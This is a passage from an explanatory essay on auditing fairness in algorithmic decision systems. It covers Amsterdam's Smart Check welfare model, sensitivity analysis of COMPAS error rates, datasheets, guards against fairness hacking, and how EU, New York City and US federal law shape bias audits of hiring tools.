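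These totals covered the model before and after reweighting, on three datasets, split by gender, nationality, parenthood and age. They were enough for a strong empiricist's audit. But the journalists couldn't read applications to judge whether their labels were right, and they had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't reproduce its split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model didn't exactly match those in its bias report.

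Totals for one characteristic at a time can also hide unfairness to people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 of 100 Dutch women, 10 of 100 Dutch men, 10 of 100 non-Dutch women and 20 of 100 non-Dutch men. The rate is 15% for each of women, men, Dutch people and non-Dutch people, although Dutch women and non-Dutch men are wrongly flagged twice as often as the other two groups. De Zwart had warned the city that reweighting by nationality could leave problems like this in place. The journalists could have asked for totals for each combination, but smaller groups make the rates less certain, and their totals may identify individuals.

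### How wrong the records would have to be

An auditor who can't check the labels can still work out how wrong they would have to be to change her conclusion. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a version for risk tools such as COMPAS, where the labels may miss people who reoffend without being arrested.

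They begin by assuming that police arrest nobody for a crime that didn't happen, and that they catch every black defendant who reoffends but miss some white ones. They admit that this is implausible, but it simplifies the calculation, and they show how to relax it. Suppose N white defendants have no new arrest, the tool flagged F of them, and h of the N reoffended without being arrested. If the tool flagged none of those h people, the true false positive rate is F/(N − h). If it flagged all of them, the rate is (F − h)/(N − h). The true rate must lie between these limits.

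In ProPublica's data, N is 1,488 and F is 349. If 296 white defendants had reoffended without being caught, both groups would have the same reoffending rate. The table shows how the error rates would then change.

| | White, as recorded | White, if COMPAS flagged all 296 | White, if it flagged none | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 4% | 29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% | 60% | 28% |
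| Share of flags that are right | 59% | 94% | 59% | 63% |

ProPublica's main finding holds under this test, since the white false positive rate stays well below the black one whichever of the hidden reoffenders COMPAS flagged. The claim that flags are about equally reliable for both groups depends much more on who was flagged. If COMPAS had flagged most of the hidden reoffenders, its flags would have been far more reliable for white defendants than for black ones. On these figures, the gap in false positive rates could remain, or even grow, if the true reoffending rates were equal, although some people had dismissed it as a side effect of different rates.

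Under these assumptions, the gap in false positive rates would disappear only if 710 white defendants, or 42% of all white reoffenders, had reoffended without being caught and COMPAS had flagged none of them. The arrest figures for robbery and assault suggest that police may instead have missed black reoffenders. In that case, 502 missed reoffenders, or 21% of all black reoffenders, would be enough to erase the gap if COMPAS had flagged every one of them. That is still an extreme case, but an auditor who tested only for missed white reoffenders would think the finding more robust than it is.

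Tests of calibration can be even more sensitive to unrecorded crimes. COMPAS passed one such test by a wide margin, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it would fail if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being recorded. When they limited how many could share a score, it took 30. Passing the test therefore shows little if some crimes go unrecorded, though 20 people would not necessarily make COMPAS seriously unfair. They also built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders. If 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, errors in the records could explain the apparent bias.

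The same method works for Smart Check. The gap in false positive rates would disappear if caseworkers had judged every Dutch applicant correctly but had been too lenient with 98 of the 177 non-Dutch applicants in the table who seemed to be wrongly flagged, or more than half. If caseworkers were instead too suspicious of non-Dutch people, the true gap was larger than the measured one. For example, if 35 of the 354 flags counted as correct were mistakes, the non-Dutch false positive rate would rise from 44% to 48%.

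*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extended sensitivity analysis to several problems at once, including wrong labels, missing people and the effects of an institution's other policies. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest may cause more people in that group to default, and then cite the defaults as a reason to refuse them loans. All 14 research datasets in the study had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

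One experiment allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The range of possible values for equalized odds then extended to the worst possible score. Across the 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the least. Demographic parity resists errors in the outcomes only because it ignores outcomes, so its robustness is not a reason to prefer it.

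These are worst cases, and in most real datasets the errors probably don't all fall in the most damaging places. Auditors can narrow the range with assumptions about where the errors are, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding more one at a time, so that readers can see which one produces the result. Sensitivity analysis shows whether knowing how many crimes police miss would change the verdict, and so whether a survey or a random check is worth paying for, but it can't show how many they miss.

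### Datasheets and self-descriptions

Much of what a moderate auditor needs to know is easier to record while creating a dataset than to reconstruct later. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues therefore proposed *datasheets for datasets*, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what people should and shouldn't use it for.

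A datasheet for Smart Check's training data would have shown that the city had already chosen to investigate the 3,400 people in it, that more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", and that staff disagreed about what the label meant. This would have given readers reason to doubt the cut-off before the pilot. But a datasheet helps only if its authors are candid and keep it up to date. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still includes the claim that the system treats almost all groups more equally than the caseworkers did.

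Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, also point out that datasheet questions mostly ask how people collected the chosen facts, not whether those were the right facts. In their example, a bank asks applicants how long they have been in their current job. The answer may be a good predictor for most people but still be an unfair basis for judging someone who has just moved to a better job.

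They propose asking people to describe themselves and comparing the description with the record. An auditor counts the details in the description that the record lacks or gives less precisely. In one of their examples, a bank's record shows only that a 21-year-old applicant's account is overdrawn. Her letter adds that she is 175 marks overdrawn because she paid for a language course, and that she has just started a job as a junior official. Smart Check counted the addresses an applicant had on file. An applicant's description might explain that she had moved three times to escape a violent partner.

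This is a good way to find out what a form leaves out, but it can't yet measure fairness. Elstner and Potthast don't define a "good" score, and longer letters will usually have more mismatches. Applicants also have a reason to present themselves well, so someone would have to check what they wrote. So far, language models have written all 30,000 letters, including the one about the language course, from 1,000 old German credit records, and made up the extra details. The letters can help test methods for spotting mismatches, but they can't show which facts real applicants think a bank has missed.

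### Limiting the auditor's discretion

The more an auditor questions, the more decisions she has to make. Critics of the interpretation thesis can object that such questioning never ends, because every check relies on records that someone could question in turn. Worse, an auditor who can choose the groups, the measure and the label can probably find a combination that gives the answer she wants.

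The second danger exists even in the simplest audits. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained models to predict which Americans have public health insurance, then varied only the evaluation. They compared racial groups separately or as majority against minority, kept or dropped small groups, and tested on the full data or on one of six subsets, such as the residents of Los Angeles. These choices give 28 ways to evaluate a model, and the same model could get very different fairness scores. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing the model or even the fairness measure. A strong empiricist also has to choose groups and measures, so refusing to question the data makes this discretion less visible but doesn't remove it.

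As a remedy, *Fairness Hacking* (2023) recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results. For Smart Check, the plan could have named the groups, the fairness measure, the method for checking labels and the largest acceptable gap.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) turn the idea of an acceptable gap into a statistical test. The auditor sets a tolerance and says which group she expects to be worse off. She then calculates a lower limit that the true gap is unlikely to fall below, and declares a violation only if that limit is above the tolerance. In the imagined pilot with 800 men and 800 women, the measured gap was 3.3 percentage points, but a simple version of this lower limit is 0.2 points, so with a tolerance of 2 points the auditor couldn't declare a violation. Tang and colleagues also offer more sensitive tests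 for early warnings, when missing a problem is worse than a false alarm.

Auditors who fix their choices in advance can miss gaps. In Amsterdam, a plan to test only for bias against non-Dutch applicants would have missed the reversal, because a test in one direction can't detect a gap in the other. A plan based on the city's own list of groups would have left out parents. Auditors should therefore be free to go beyond their plan, as long as they report unplanned findings separately and check them on new data.

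When nobody can settle a choice in advance, the auditor can run a multiverse analysis and report the range of results. If the gap is between 12 and 18 points under every option, the choice hardly matters. If the gap ranges from −5 to 18 points, the audit hasn't settled the question. Someone could still rig the list of options, but if the list is published, critics can challenge specific choices on it.

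An auditor can end an audit with doubts remaining, as long as none of them could change the decision. If a gap would remain under any plausible error in the labels, she doesn't need to know exactly how many labels are wrong. Otherwise, she knows to find that out next. A deadline or a budget may run out first, so the plan also has to cover what happens if the result is still unclear.

That rule decides who bears the burden of proof. By the test in the previous example, the city would have had too little evidence to conclude that Smart Check was biased against women. But Groot Wassink wanted assurance that the model did not discriminate, and the evidence was too weak for that as well, so the system was ended. It would have kept running if the city had required proof of bias instead. The stricter rule seems right for a new system that can send investigators to people's homes, but choosing it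 depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse, and the caseworkers would not have met the same standard.

Stopping rules also prevent people from repeating a test until they like the result. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, which could have produced a better system. But suppose a biased model has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the city adjusts it without fixing the bias and tests it five times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A plan that allowed more attempts would need to limit their number in advance or set a higher standard for each one.

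## What audit laws assume about data

Amsterdam's officials themselves chose the groups, the fairness measure and the standard of proof for Smart Check. When a law requires an audit, lawmakers make some of these choices in advance. Some laws require only a count of who passed the screening, while others require an explanation of what the records measure.

Suppose a company sells software that scores applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs. The company trained it on managers' ratings of past supervisors, so the construct is skill at the job and the target label is a manager's rating. The software recommends 500 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women, and an employer interviews everyone it recommends. The questions an auditor has to ask about this gap depend on whether European, New York City or US federal law applies.

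### Europe: stating what the data measure

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on uses it lists as high-risk, such as filtering job applications. The current rules, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, require developers to manage how they collect, label and clean the data they use to train and test systems for these uses. Developers must also formulate their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent".

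These duties fit the interpretation thesis well, because they treat labelling and cleaning as decisions that someone could get wrong. The warehouse company would have to state its assumption that managers' ratings measure skill. Under the same rule, the designers of the hospital software would have had to state their assumption that spending measures medical need, and a colleague might then have questioned it.

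Stating an assumption doesn't test it, but developers also have a separate duty to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against them. Article 10 emphasizes systems whose outputs affect their future inputs, as in the simulation of police patrols in Oakland. It doesn't set a fairness measure or a maximum gap, so developers can choose a measure that suits the system or one that makes it look fairer than it is.

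Another part of Article 10 is closer to moderate empiricism. Datasets must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and gaps. A record can contain an error only if there is a fact it should match. There is clearly such a fact for a date of birth, but it is less clear that there is one for a rating of 3 out of 5, since two honest managers may value different things in a supervisor. The Commission's summary of the article, which isn't legally binding, leaves out "to the best extent possible" and so describes a standard that hardly any dataset could meet.

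The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A hiring tool on the market by the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The warehouse company could therefore avoid Article 10 for years by selling its software to private employers now and not changing its design significantly.

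The regulation also changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex. An auditor may need this data to compare groups. The original Article 10 let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a replaces that permission and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Article 4a is already in force, so developers can use it to prepare for 2027.

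An organisation may use sensitive data to check for bias only if it cannot do so effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Nobody may pass the sensitive data to other parties, and the organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions protect people from misuse of their records but also make an audit harder to repeat. Smart Check's bias reversed between the first tests and the pilot. A developer that deleted its ethnicity data after correcting a model would need to collect more to notice a similar reversal. The ban on sharing could also keep the records from journalists and other outside investigators.

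### New York: counting who gets through

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor's main task is to calculate an *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

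The warehouse software selects 50% of men and 39% of women, so the ratio for women is 0.39/0.50, or 0.78. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear when race and sex are analyzed separately.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful difference. New York requires the ratio but sets no minimum. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the agency that enforces the law, confirms that employers don't have to take "any specific actions" after a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

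The ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. It would also be 0.78 if the software had selected 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, but the standard error of that 11-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 2 points.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the shares of each group who score above the median. This can miss a disparity at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, of whom 16 are men. The official ratio is 1.00, but women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

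The calculation does not depend on whether the tool measures ability to do the job. One worked example in the city's rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It places 64.2% of Hispanic applicants and 37.5% of white applicants above the median, a ratio of 0.58. The auditor doesn't have to find out what culture fit means or whether people who have it work any better. Software that picked names at random would produce ratios close to 1 if there were enough applicants. An accurate test of a skill could produce a low ratio because one group had less chance to learn that skill.

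Like demographic parity, the impact ratio doesn't use ratings, so biased ratings can't distort it, but it also can't show whether a gap between groups is justified.

### Small groups and missing answers

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though she must still publish its size and selection rate and explain why she excluded it. In another of the city's worked examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American or Alaska Native women, at 0.79. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, so the auditor could leave their ratio out. This is statistically defensible, because selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But some groups are small at nearly every employer, and if each audit excludes them, nobody may ever check how they fare. Combining several years of records would be a better solution.

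People whose race or sex is unknown don't count towards any ratio, and the auditor only has to report how many there are. The same example has 250 such people. The tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black, which gives a ratio of 0.84 compared with white applicants. If all 250 were also Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all.

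Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this method to the 116 New York audits they could find. Of these, 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked this information for far more people than they included. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below it if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

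The city doesn't let auditors fill these gaps by inferring race. If there are too few records, auditors can use other employers' records or *test data*, meaning data that don't come from real use of the tool. The city sets no standards for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores, so the ratios in those audits describe the generator rather than the hiring tool.

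### Whether employers comply

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the New York law covers them. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a score and an interview doesn't need an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from the result, which is that a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

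Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The published ratios are therefore a selected sample, and employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Even if every published ratio were good, that wouldn't show that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found little wrong, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations. They add that most of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints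 line failed to reach the right agency, and that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that carries out these audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business. But their account includes the city's reply, which said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, and it can't infer much from the low number if people who try to complain can't get through.

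New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could look at what the impact ratio leaves out, including whether the people a tool selects do the job well.

### American federal law: asking an employer to justify a gap

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer can break the law without intending to discriminate. The company required a high school diploma for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black people than white people, and it hadn't shown that the diploma was related to job performance. Courts call this *disparate impact*, and Congress added it to Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

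A disparate impact case has up to three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a gap between groups that is unlikely to be due to chance. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes that an employer who succeeds isn't liable for the gap. But the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another practice that would have worked as well with less effect on the disadvantaged group.

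Under this approach, a gap is a reason to ask for an explanation, but the selection records don't settle the case. That is sensible because many different histories can produce the same table, as the Berkeley admissions figures showed. The employer has to supply the explanation because it usually knows most about the job.

The explanation depends on data too. The warehouse employer might show that supervisors with high scores later got good ratings from their managers. But the software was trained on earlier ratings from managers. If managers underrate women, the scores and the later ratings will agree because they share the same error.

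### The 2025 executive order

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact rules. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), argues that these rules create "a near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. On this view, employers protect themselves by balancing their workforces by race, which is itself discrimination, and by giving up useful tests of skill. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) presents the order as a return to the true promise of the civil rights movement.

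Supporters can cite the case of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal discrimination against the firefighters who had done well. The case shows that fear of being sued can lead to decisions based on race, and that courts were already limiting such decisions before the order.

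*Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights groups, accuses the administration of fundamentally misunderstanding the law. It also objects that the order pushes agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift earlier judgments. The order's summary of disparate impact also leaves out the employer's chance to justify the gap. A law against only intentional discrimination would miss many faults in software. The designers of the hospital algorithm, for example, didn't give it patients' race and probably never meant to disadvantage anyone.

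Both sides could accept that a gap alone doesn't prove discrimination. They disagree about what employers do when a gap can lead to a lawsuit. The rule improves hiring if most employers respond by checking whether their tests predict good work, but the complaint in the order is fair if most adjust their numbers or drop good tests. Evidence about how employers behave would help settle this, but neither the order nor one well-known case provides much of it.

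The order couldn't repeal Title VII, which only Congress can change, so workers could still sue employers on their own, but they could expect much less help from federal agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

States and cities have moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it. That August, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) wrote that state and local regulators were accelerating their efforts. Under the order, the Attorney General must consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, so these laws may face challenges.

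### One hiring tool under three sets of rules

The table applies each set of rules to the warehouse software. The European column assumes that the duties have begun and that the software isn't exempt.

| Question about the software | EU, Article 10 | New York City, Local Law 144 | US disparate-impact law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it select women less often than men? | Part of a general search for bias, with no set formula | Yes, with a ratio of 0.78 | Yes, and chance is an unlikely explanation |
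| Do managers' ratings measure skill at the job? | The developer must state this assumption | Not asked | Asked if the employer relies on the ratings to justify the gap |
| Who is missing from the data? | The developer must look for gaps that matter | The auditor counts people of unknown race or sex | Asked if either side raises it |
| Would another method produce a smaller gap? | The developer must take appropriate measures against bias | Not asked | Asked if the employer justifies the gap |
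| What follows from a bad answer? | The developer must deal with the problem | The employer publishes the ratio | The employer may lose in court |

Who asks the questions also varies. New York requires an independent auditor. In a US lawsuit, each side usually hires its own experts. The EU lets developers of hiring software assess their own compliance, so its most probing questions may be left to the people with the most to lose from answering honestly.

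If the software had recommended 500 men and 500 women, the New York ratio would be 1.00 and a worker would have no gap between the sexes to challenge in court. Only the European rules would then require anyone to ask what managers' ratings measure. Even those rules don't specifically require the developer to compare the ratings with something managers don't control, such as how many orders each warehouse sent out late.
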